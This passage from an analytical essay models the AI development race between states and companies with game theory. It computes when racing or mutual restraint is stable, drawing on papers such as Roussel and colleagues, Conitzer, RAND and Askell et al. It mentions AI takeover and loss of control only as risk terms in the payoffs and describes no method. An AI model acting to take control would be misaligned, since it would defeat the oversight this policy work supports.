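The risks in the second row are an AI takeover, misuse of an obedient AGI, a preventive war, a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first. The paper also argues that speed hinders safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

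Oddly, they subtract these risks from P but leave T at 4, even though a country that races alone also gives its researchers less time and can lose control of what it builds. Lowering P alone cannot make mutual restraint stable. If they had subtracted the same risks from T, they might have reached R > T at this step.

In the third row, T falls because being first may not be enough to dominate. A country might need a large lead, and its rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centre before it got one. AI that rapidly improves itself could create a big enough lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage. R and T are now equal, so neither country gains or loses by abandoning mutual restraint. But if its rival is racing, a country does better by racing than by holding back, so it would race if it had even slight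 doubts about the rival.

So the result depends on the last step, which raises R to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base this increase on joint safety research, shared standards and other benefits of cooperation. Some of these benefits would come from the rival itself, so they belong in R. But the two researchers also recommend enforceable agreements, perhaps backed by economic sanctions, and a penalty imposed by outsiders would not make restraint self-enforcing. They are unsure about deterrence, because a threat to attack data centres could start a war. Their final table is a good reason to negotiate, but weaker evidence that restraint would last without enforcement.

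Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, derive R > T without adding any benefits. They accept what supporters of a race believe about artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and argue that these beliefs imply racing would be disastrous. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, China would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it was finished. If the system could defeat any army, losing control of it would be as bad as losing a war. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy.

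The paper's illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Its table gives the 2 to the state that cooperates alone and the 0 to the one that races, but the argument works only if these are swapped.) A more decisive lead makes the prize bigger, but it also gives the loser more reason to attack and makes a loss of control more damaging. So the belief that "winner takes all" is not enough to establish T > R.

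They consider three ways in which a country might avoid a war. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The country might hide its project, but that would be difficult given the data centres and electricity it would need. Or the rival might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but then the race would be very close, with no time for safety. This last reply concerns P, the value of racing together, and does not lower the value of racing alone.

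Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that a state cares above all about its own survival, which they call defensive realism. Such a state has little to gain by dominating a rival that has stopped, because that rival has no superintelligence to threaten it with. A state that wants to rule the world, or to get rich first, has more to gain and may still rank T above R.

One objection is that a leader may think the danger is small. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* accepts that a low enough estimate restores the prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a leader who thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good faces a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate the risk at below 10%. The leader's choice depends on their own estimate, so outside experts can be right that the danger is much greater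 and still fail to predict what the leader will do.

This reply is correct but incomplete. One confident leader is enough to make restraint fail, but that leader must be confident about more than engineering. A leader who is sure that the AI will obey still has to consider the risk of a preventive attack, or who will give the AI its orders.

Companies can ignore some of these dangers more easily than countries can. OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to fear that the other will bomb their data centres, and the end of democracy would not necessarily lower a company's profits. Companies still face accidents and loss of control, but Catalini and colleagues argue that firms that deploy AI without checking it properly keep the gains while society bears much of the risk. Racing while a rival holds back can therefore be worthwhile for a company when it would not be for the country where it is based.

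### Does racing still help once the rival races?

Both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma assume that a country is better off racing if its rival is racing. The usual argument is that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, so the country faces the danger anyway and might as well try to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, a "suicide region" in which states race to deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it, because coming first is still better than coming second. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that, above a certain market size, firms also race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

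Suppose leading is worth 10, following is worth 0, and the shared danger lowers each side's payoff by 30. The leader gets −20 and the follower −30, so leading is better. If the danger lowers each payoff by 300, the figures are −290 and −300. Leading stays better by 10 however large the danger is, because both payoffs fall by the same amount.

It cancels only because someone is already racing. If neither side races, each gets 0, which is better than the −20 or −290 that a lone racer would get. So R > T, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium if both sides choose once and simultaneously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs as they are. With payoffs like these, a pause could work without changing them, but each side would have to believe that the other was really pausing, which may be difficult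 to achieve.

The cancelling also assumes that a second racer adds no further danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. In its model, two players, each "a company, or a country, or whatever entity", decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and exposes both players to expected damage of 3/2.

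If the damage adds up, a player whose rival has started gets −3/2 by holding back and 1 − 3 = −2 by starting as well. Holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, so the game is harmony. If two processes do no more damage than one, starting as well gives 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, which is better than the −3/2 from holding back. Conitzer calls this version a stag hunt.

Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the materials are as bad as they fear, one candle will burn down the whole house. A neighbour who lived alone would never light one. But if the person next door already has, the house is at risk anyway and there is little reason to go without. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in this situation, and suggests that the neighbours did so out of habit, having lit small candles for years and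 kept going when the shops had only large ones. AI developers may similarly have become used to racing when it was less dangerous.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions, as Conitzer says, and depends on what might go wrong. If each developer that races has an independent 10% chance of causing a fatal accident, a second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. If the danger is that nobody's safety methods work on systems of a certain power, one developer is enough to cause the accident, and a second adds very little risk.

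The second racer might even reduce the danger if it is more careful and can finish first. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10%.

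The example also depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose that a loss of control is three times as bad as Chinese dominance, and that China would keep control of its system. Building now then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and holding back has one of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the government holds back. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the first atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, states in an AGI race take the opposite view and see the loss of sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will, partly because extinction may be much worse than defeat.

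If joining a rival's race does make things worse, and winning alone is still attractive, the game is chicken. In *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* (1971), the political scientist Glenn Snyder associated the prisoner's dilemma with arms races, in which each side arms for fear of being exploited, and chicken with crises, in which each side tries to make the other back down.

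*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares competition between AI companies to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. One weakness of the comparison is that it likens companies to states. Another is that either superpower could have ended the crisis by backing down, whereas an AI company that backs down ends the danger only if the race itself was the cause. If its rival's system is dangerous regardless of the race, the company loses its market and is no safer.

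Young (2025) suggests in *Who's Driving?* that the greatest near-term danger may be the fight over who controls AGI, and compares it to passengers who crash a car by struggling for the steering wheel. This comparison suits chicken better, although his case does not rest on that game. A passenger who lets go may not like the destination but avoids the crash, so S is better than P. This ranking fits sabotage and war between states, where the conflict does the damage. It also fits two companies that skip tests because the race between them is close, provided that if one dropped back, the other would slow down and do the tests.

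### Is mutual delay worth its cost?

People who think the danger is small and the losses from delay are large may prefer racing together to waiting together, which makes the game a deadlock. In the version of Conitzer's game where the damage adds up, this happens if each process lowers each player's payoff by only 1/4. Each player then gets 1/2 if both go ahead and 0 if neither does.

American officials often talk this way. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment between humans and AI. He was talking about a race, in which he said that "speed wins". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause to work on safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He was describing what happens if America pauses and China does not. Both men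 are comparing P, the payoff when both sides race, with S, the payoff from holding back alone. P is higher than S in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, so someone in either could agree with them.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, comes closer. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes his warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". If China stopped too, its advantage would disappear, but the lost innovation and extra bureaucracy would remain. He would be in a deadlock if those two drawbacks alone outweighed the added safety for him, but the quotation doesn't show whether they do.

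Sarah Kreps argues directly for P > R in Perry World House's 2025 collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. She thinks much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A mutual delay would prolong that period, so faster development could make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rapid development encourages developers to cut corners and could lead to accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument works only if the danger falls once AGI exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect misuse and loss of control to remain possible long afterwards, as systems become more powerful.

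Two of the arguments they list for racing also support the deadlock ranking. One is that AGI could cure diseases and slow ageing, so more people die with every year of delay. An elderly leader might also want AGI sooner to extend his own life. The other is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing development slows their work too. If both arguments were entirely right, waiting together would do great harm and very little good, and P would exceed R.

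Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of the necessary work is political. Better AI will not by itself produce an agreement between China and the United States, and legislatures need time to debate new laws. They add that a test for dangerous abilities is of little use to a developer that cannot stop when the system fails it. A delay can therefore be useful, but only if people use it to write the laws and run the tests, since otherwise it would have most of the drawbacks of a pause and few of the benefits.

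*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the opposing case, that a country should prefer mutual restraint to a race with an uncertain winner. If everyone slows down, the risk falls, governments have time to act, and nobody loses ground to a competitor. A country might be glad to have raced if it ended up dominant, but it cannot know beforehand that it will win.

That is a good argument for R > P, at least for anyone who takes the risk seriously. The same work says that the losses from an unsafe system would outweigh even enormous competitive gains. If those include the gains from racing alone, then R > T as well, and the situation it presents as a tragedy of individually rational choices is a trust dilemma.

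The claim that nobody loses ground when both wait is also easier to defend for the two leading countries than for two companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI both wait six months, they keep their positions relative to each other, but Google and Meta can catch up with both. Each would also go six months without revenue from its new system while still paying for the computers that trained it. Even if neither company feared the other, both could reasonably prefer racing together to waiting together because of what they would lose to a third.

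## From estimates to a class: where the game changes

Many disputes about how the payoffs rank are disagreements about quantities. Whether a developer gains by racing alone depends on how much racing improves its chance of winning, how much it adds to the chance of disaster, and how bad the disaster would be compared with winning. Estimates of these three quantities are enough to calculate R, T, S and P and identify which game the developers are playing. The calculation also shows how wrong an estimate can be before the answer changes.

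*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) is the usual starting point for such models. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and its value to each of the other teams is 1 minus the teams' "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

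Each team cuts its safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

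More surprisingly, the danger can grow when teams know more, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. If the maximum capability is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 take no risks when neither knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

Safety can take any value in this model, so there are no separate acts of racing and holding back to rank. A disaster can also never be worse than a hated rival's success. Roussel and colleagues changed both features in their May 2026 preprint.

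### Calculating the four payoffs

The players are two states, but the arithmetic is the same for two companies. A player that holds back has no chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that races has a 15% chance of causing one if it wins. The loss from a catastrophe is C, in units where winning safely is worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, is 0 if coming second is as good as winning and 1 if coming second is worth nothing. The last input is technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), and the larger it is, the less a lead counts.

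A player's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + e^(−lead/σ))

The lead is the player's capability minus its rival's. Racing works like an extra 0.15 of capability, so a player adds 0.15 to its lead if it races alone and subtracts 0.15 if only its rival races. The player's expected payoff is then:

(chance of winning) × [(1 − a) − aC] + (chance of losing) × [(1 − b)(1 − W) − bC]

Here a is the chance that the player causes a catastrophe if it wins, and b is the chance that its rival causes one if the rival wins. Each chance is 0 for a player that holds back and 0.15 for one that races.

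Suppose two developers are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both do the same thing, each wins half the time. If one races alone, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%, and the other's is 18%. With C = 1, the payoff from racing alone is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) ≈ 0.57. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| Cost of catastrophe | R | T | S | P | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
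| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Stag hunt |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony |

The chance of a catastrophe is the same in all these rows, which differ only in how bad the developers think one would be.

### The two boundaries

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt where R equals T. If the rival holds back, racing raises a developer's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5%, a gain of 19.5 points. It also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. Racing alone is therefore worthwhile only if C is less than 19.5 ÷ 12.3, or about 1.59.

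The game changes from a stag hunt to harmony where S equals P. If the rival is racing, a developer that holds back cuts its chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win anyway. Lowering the chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points to lower the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 makes sense only if C is above about 8.86.

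Roussel and colleagues call these the cooperation threshold and the unilateral break threshold. Each player has one of each. If q is the 15% risk from racing and L is the player's chance of losing when both do the same thing, the general formulas are:

R = T when C = (W/q) × (1 − e^(−q/σ)) × L − 1

S = P when C = ((1 − q)W/q) × (e^(q/σ) − 1) × L − 1

The gap between 1.59 and 8.86 is wide. In the part where C exceeds 2.83, racing together is still an equilibrium even though its expected payoff is negative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a higher cost of catastrophe only widens this "suicide region". In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, the region has an upper end, because holding back still lowers the danger slightly when the rival races.

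They sort the results into four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both developers to race. Trust has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and Safe Harmony has only mutual restraint. When the developers are equal, these three worlds match the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and harmony, respectively. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one developer is ahead.

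### When one developer is ahead

A lead moves the two developers' thresholds in opposite directions. The leader has less to gain by racing because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard will probably lose unless it races.

| Lead | Leader: R = T | Leader: S = P | Laggard: R = T | Laggard: S = P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

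Suppose the lead is 0.2 and C is 2.5, which puts the game in the Subversion world. The leader is above both of its thresholds, so it holds back whatever the laggard does. The laggard always races because it is below both of its thresholds, and racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader could race too, but it would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 15% and reduce its own payoff from 0.48 to 0.37, so it tolerates the laggard's racing.

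If C is 5, the leader still always holds back, but the laggard has passed its first threshold and now does whatever it expects the leader to do. Since it knows the leader won't race, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. Judged by its stable outcomes, this game is Safe Harmony, although only the leader has a harmony ranking.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, argues that cooperation is harder between close front-runners because each has more to gain by not reciprocating. The table supports this at a cost of 5, where a lead of 0.2 helps cooperation because equal developers could also end up racing together. At a cost of 2.5, the same lead hurts cooperation, because equal developers could sustain mutual restraint and a laggard will not. The Trust world disappears once the lead passes about 0.13, because beyond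 that point the leader stops responding to a race before the laggard becomes willing to wait.

There is a little evidence that people behave like this, but it is weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people played companies racing in pairs. Those who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after neither of their preregistered predictions had held up, and the effect of a lead was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The risk was also private to each player, unlike C.

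### What the model assumes about a pause

The model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe. If a developer that holds back still has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and the chances of winning stay the same, the boundaries for C between equal developers rise from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 2.7 and 13.8. A C of 2 then gives a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, and a C of 10 gives a stag hunt instead of harmony.

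In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives a reason to doubt that pauses are safe. In Gan's model of competing AI companies, danger comes both from training more capable systems and from using existing ones, and a pause stops only the training. If all the danger came from use, at a steady rate for every system, slower development would increase total risk by lengthening the exposure.

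In Gan's main scenario, half the danger comes from each source, and delay helps a great deal because safety researchers keep learning. If three companies race, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common speed limit extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The scenario therefore shows how much delay might help, but not whether real companies would race.

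Roussel and colleagues also assume that somebody still wins while both sides are pausing, which is odd for a moratorium. R is 0.50 only because each side keeps an even chance of building a safe superintelligence. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but raising it only makes the winner harder to predict and doesn't allow for an outcome in which nobody wins.

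The game would be quite different if a pause really stopped development. Suppose nobody wins while both developers hold back, a lone racer is certain to win, and having no superintelligence is worth 0, the same as coming second. Then R is 0, T is 0.85 − 0.15C, P is 0.425 − 0.15C and S is −0.15C. When C is below 2.83, the game is a deadlock, which Roussel and colleagues' version can never produce. It is a prisoner's dilemma when C is between 2.83 and 5.67, and a stag hunt when C is higher. It is never harmony, because a developer that holds back alone can't stop the other from building superintelligence.

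This may be too harsh, since a country would probably prefer a world without superintelligence to one in which its rival has it. If the world without it is worth 0.3, the game stops being a deadlock at a C of 0.83 and becomes a stag hunt at 3.67. Anyone estimating the payoffs still has to say whether "holding back" means developing carefully or not developing at all, because at a C of 3 careful development gives a stag hunt and no development gives a prisoner's dilemma.

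### Where the risk and its cost come from

The 15% risk is also an input, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and that an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These forecasts are about how AI will turn out overall, but the model's input should be only the extra risk from racing, which could be much smaller.

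Raising the 15% moves the two boundaries for equal developers in opposite directions, because in this model a developer that takes more risk also gains more speed. The boundaries are 2.93 and 5.16 at 5%, and 0.58 and 21.27 at 30%. So a more dangerous race makes mutual restraint stable at a lower C, but also makes a developer more reluctant to hold back once its rival has started racing.

C is even harder to estimate. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, government summits and opinion polls, including one from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But a poll like this doesn't separate how likely people think a catastrophe is from how bad they think it would be, and it doesn't show how a head of government compares catastrophe with winning.

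C could be very large for a state that counts its citizens' lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of life at which a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is $10 million per life, or more than a hundred years of average income. If winning were worth ten years of national income, C would exceed 10 and equal developers would be in harmony. This is a large extrapolation, since what people pay to avoid small risks may be a poor guide to the value of everyone's survival.

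A company may arrive at a much lower number because its losses may be limited to what it can pay, as Askell and colleagues point out. Suppose a company stands to gain $2 trillion by winning safely and to lose at most $1 trillion in a catastrophe, both compared with coming second. Its C is 0.5, well within the range that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

### A simpler model with one boundary

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses a model with fewer inputs. Two countries each choose between baseline and accelerated development, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The first and second movers get different payoffs. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, c. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates comes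 first with probability x, which is below 0.5.

Say that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and x is 0.3. Then:

- R = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- T = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − c = 8.2 − c
- P = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − c = 7 − c
- S = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 − c = 5.8 − c

If c is below 1.2, T exceeds R and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 1.2, they are in a stag hunt. In general, the boundary is where c equals (0.5 − x) times the difference between the first mover's and the second mover's payoffs.

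There is no second boundary, because P is always 1.2 above S. Even a c of 100 leaves the countries in a stag hunt. As in the stag hunt version of Conitzer's game, a second racer adds nothing to the damage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer did add to it. In the example, if the second country's acceleration did more than 1.2 of additional damage to each side, holding back would become the best response to a racing rival. The game would then be harmony if c were above 1.2 and chicken if it were below.

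Without that change, neither class fits their assumptions. Holding back against a racing rival would be better than racing if the slower country were more likely to come first, or if coming second were better than coming first. (The report's appendix combines these two conditions as one route to chicken, but together they cancel out.) Chicken would also require c to be negative, so that acceleration benefited everyone.

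Abraham and colleagues then let development go on for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have. In the simplest version, each country picks one speed and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an average of nine rounds will pass without it, so interim returns count nine times.

This can reverse the one-shot result. With c at 3, racing alone is worth 5.2 when AGI arrives and waiting together is worth 7, a difference of 1.8. But if racing alone also earns over 0.2 more than waiting together in each of the nine earlier rounds, it becomes the better choice and mutual restraint breaks down. For companies, these earlier earnings could matter more than the final prize, since they sell each new model along the way. Earlier rounds can also make restraint stable. With c at 1, racing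 alone is ahead by only 0.2 at the end, so waiting together needs to earn just slightly more per round to make up the difference.

### What moves each payoff

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate. Each of the other four corresponds to a payoff.

| Factor | Change | Boundary it can cross |
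|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher estimate of the chance that the rival holds back | None |
| Shared upside | R rises | R = T |
| Low advantage | T falls | R = T |
| Low exposure | S rises | S = P |
| Shared downside | P falls | S = P |

Trust can change what a developer does without changing how it ranks the outcomes. Askell and colleagues note that in chicken, more trust makes cooperation less likely. Shared downside can also turn a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma if P falls below R, a change the table leaves out.

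Real measures usually move several payoffs at once. Customers can lower T and P by paying less for unsafe systems, and raise R and S by paying more for safe ones. Fines and liability also lower T, but restraint that depends on them is not self-enforcing. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A cautious leading developer that believed this promise would have less to lose by holding back, so its S would rise.

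Askell and colleagues define the payoffs by what companies believe, so new information alone can change them. A company that learns its rival's system is less dangerous than it had thought will raise its estimate of S. They also accept that the advantage of being first may be small in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In that case, T is lower than in most models of a race.

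The same list helps explain why the boundaries in Roussel and colleagues' model are so far apart. For equal developers, each extra unit of C lowers T and S by 0.123 and P by 0.15, and leaves R unchanged. R therefore rises by 0.123 relative to T, but S rises by only 0.027 relative to P. A campaign to convince developers that a catastrophe would be terrible can make mutual restraint stable fairly easily, but it would have to convince them that the catastrophe would be much worse to make a developer wait while its rival races.

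Sharing the prize favors restraint in both comparisons. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, R rises by 0.15 and T by only 0.05, while S rises by 0.21 and P by 0.13. Once W is below about 0.39, R exceeds T even if C is zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that sharing enough of the prize would stop players racing at an expected loss. It suggests windfall clauses, which are commitments to give away part of any enormous profits. Someone would need to enforce such a clause, unless each winner had its own reasons to pay.

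### When the estimates span a boundary

Nobody knows C to within a factor of two, so its plausible range will often cover more than one class. An analyst should then report every class in the range and the values of C at which the class changes. Suppose that, for two equal developers, C is between 1 and 4, W is between 0.7 and 1, and σ is between 0.1 and 0.2. The extreme values of W and σ give the following boundaries.

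| W | σ | R = T at | S = P at | Class for C from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Prisoner's dilemma, then stag hunt |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 | Stag hunt, then harmony |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 | Stag hunt, then harmony |

The estimates allow three classes of game, but mutual restraint is an equilibrium almost everywhere in this range. The exceptions have a C below 1.59, a W close to 1 and a σ close to 0.1. An analyst who wants to narrow the answer would therefore learn more from finding out whether coming second is really worthless than from working out whether C is 3 or 4. The estimates leave open whether mutual racing is stable too.

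Who is uncertain also matters. If a developer itself thinks C is equally likely to be 1 or 10, it can use the average, 5.5, because its expected payoffs change in proportion to C. That puts it in a stag hunt. But if the developer has settled on 1 or 10 and an outside analyst doesn't know which, the developer is in either a prisoner's dilemma or harmony. Using the average would wrongly put it in a stag hunt, the one class the analyst can rule out.

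Mutual restraint needs R to exceed T for both developers, so the analyst has to combine the judgements about each one. If each developer has a 70% chance of ranking R above T, the chance that both do is 49% if their views are independent. It could be as high as 70% if they read the same evidence and think alike, or as low as 40% if one tends to be relaxed when the other is worried.

The report should also give the size of the margin between R and T. At a C of 1.6, R exceeds T by only about 0.001, so an ambitious executive or one impatient investor could push T above R. At a C of 3, the margin is 0.17. Both games are stag hunts, but an analyst could reasonably describe the first only as "on the boundary with a prisoner's dilemma".

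## When both restraint and racing are stable: trust, promises and signals

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the payoffs alone don't guarantee restraint. Whether developer A holds back depends on how likely it thinks developer B is to do the same.

### How confident a developer has to be

Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability x. Holding back is then worth xR + (1 − x)S to A on average, and racing is worth xT + (1 − x)P. Holding back is at least as good if x(R − T) is no smaller than (1 − x)(P − S), so x has to be at least:

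(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

R − T is what A loses by racing when B would have waited, and P − S is what A loses by waiting when B races. In the earlier stag hunt with a shared accident, R is 10, T is 8, P is −1 and S is −2, so A needs to be about 33% sure that B will wait before waiting is the better choice. If waiting alone would bankrupt A and S is −200, A needs to be about 99% sure.

The payoffs already calculated for two equal developers, with Roussel and colleagues' formula, vary just as widely.

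| Cost of catastrophe | R − T | P − S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 99% |
| C = 2 | 0.050 | 0.188 | 79% |
| C = 2.92 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 50% |
| C = 5 | 0.418 | 0.106 | 20% |
| C = 8 | 0.786 | 0.024 | 3% |

All five rows are stag hunts. At a C of 8, a developer would wait even if it strongly suspected its rival of racing, while at 1.6 almost any doubt would make it race. Sharing the prize helps a good deal when C is near the low end of this range. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will wait drops from 79% to 42% at a C of 2.

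In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, R − T is c − 1.2 and P − S is always 1.2, so the confidence needed is 1.2 divided by c. It is 80% when c is 1.5 and 10% when c is 12. No danger is large enough to turn that game into harmony, but when the danger is large, a developer will hold back even with very little trust in the other, which is nearly as good in practice.

A developer with no idea what its rival will do might treat restraint and racing as equally likely. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988), introduced the term *risk-dominant* for the outcome that two such players would reach in a symmetric game. Mutual restraint is risk-dominant if each developer needs less than 50% confidence in the other's restraint to hold back, and mutual racing is risk-dominant if each needs more. For equal developers, the risk-dominant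 outcome changes at a C of about 2.92. When C is between 1.59 and 2.92, both developers like mutual restraint best and neither would abandon it alone, but racing is the safer choice.

Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players would choose the outcome that both prefer, and used risk dominance only when no outcome was better for both. Harsanyi dropped this priority in a 1995 paper. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme had already given a stronger reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. They assumed that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error.

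Suppose each developer estimates C slightly wrongly and knows that the other does too. A developer with a very low estimate races and one with a very high estimate waits, whatever either expects of its rival. Some estimate in between leaves a developer undecided. A developer with this estimate thinks its rival's is as likely to be higher as lower, so it gives the rival an even chance of waiting. An even chance leaves a developer undecided only if C is 2.92. Both developers therefore race if C is clearly below 2.92 and wait if it is clearly above. Real executives may not follow the long chain of reasoning about each other that this conclusion requires, but the argument is still a reason to treat 2.92 as a more useful boundary than 1.59.

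Harsanyi and Selten's idea extends to unequal developers. Mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the confidence levels that A and B need add up to less than 100%. When C is 3, equal developers need 48% each. If one has a lead of 0.1, the leader needs 17% and the laggard needs 86%, a total of 103%, so racing becomes risk-dominant. Even a small lead can undermine restraint in this range, because the laggard would gain little if both held back and would lose more if it held back while its rival raced.

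### Promises that both sides want to make

The developers could try to build confidence by promising each other to wait. Robert Aumann's 1990 paper, *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, disputes that they would keep such a promise just because waiting is best for each as long as the other does. In his example, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, so each player needs to be 87.5% sure that the other will wait.

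Suppose A promises to hold back. If A means it, A wants B to hold back too, because A then gets 9 instead of 0. If A secretly intends to race, it still wants B to hold back, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. A would make the same promise either way, so B learns nothing from it. The same goes for B's promise. Neither player would gain by abandoning mutual restraint alone, but if they doubted each other before they promised, they have just as much reason to doubt each other afterwards.

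The argument depends on T being greater than P, as it always is in Roussel and colleagues' model. When C is 2, a developer that races gets 0.45 if its rival waits and 0.125 if its rival races too. Fooling the rival into waiting therefore gains it 0.32, almost a third of the value of winning safely. In Conitzer's version of the stag hunt, a player that goes ahead gets −1/2 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to lie. In the Assurance game, where customers want systems that work together, a developer that plans to release early would want its rival to know that.

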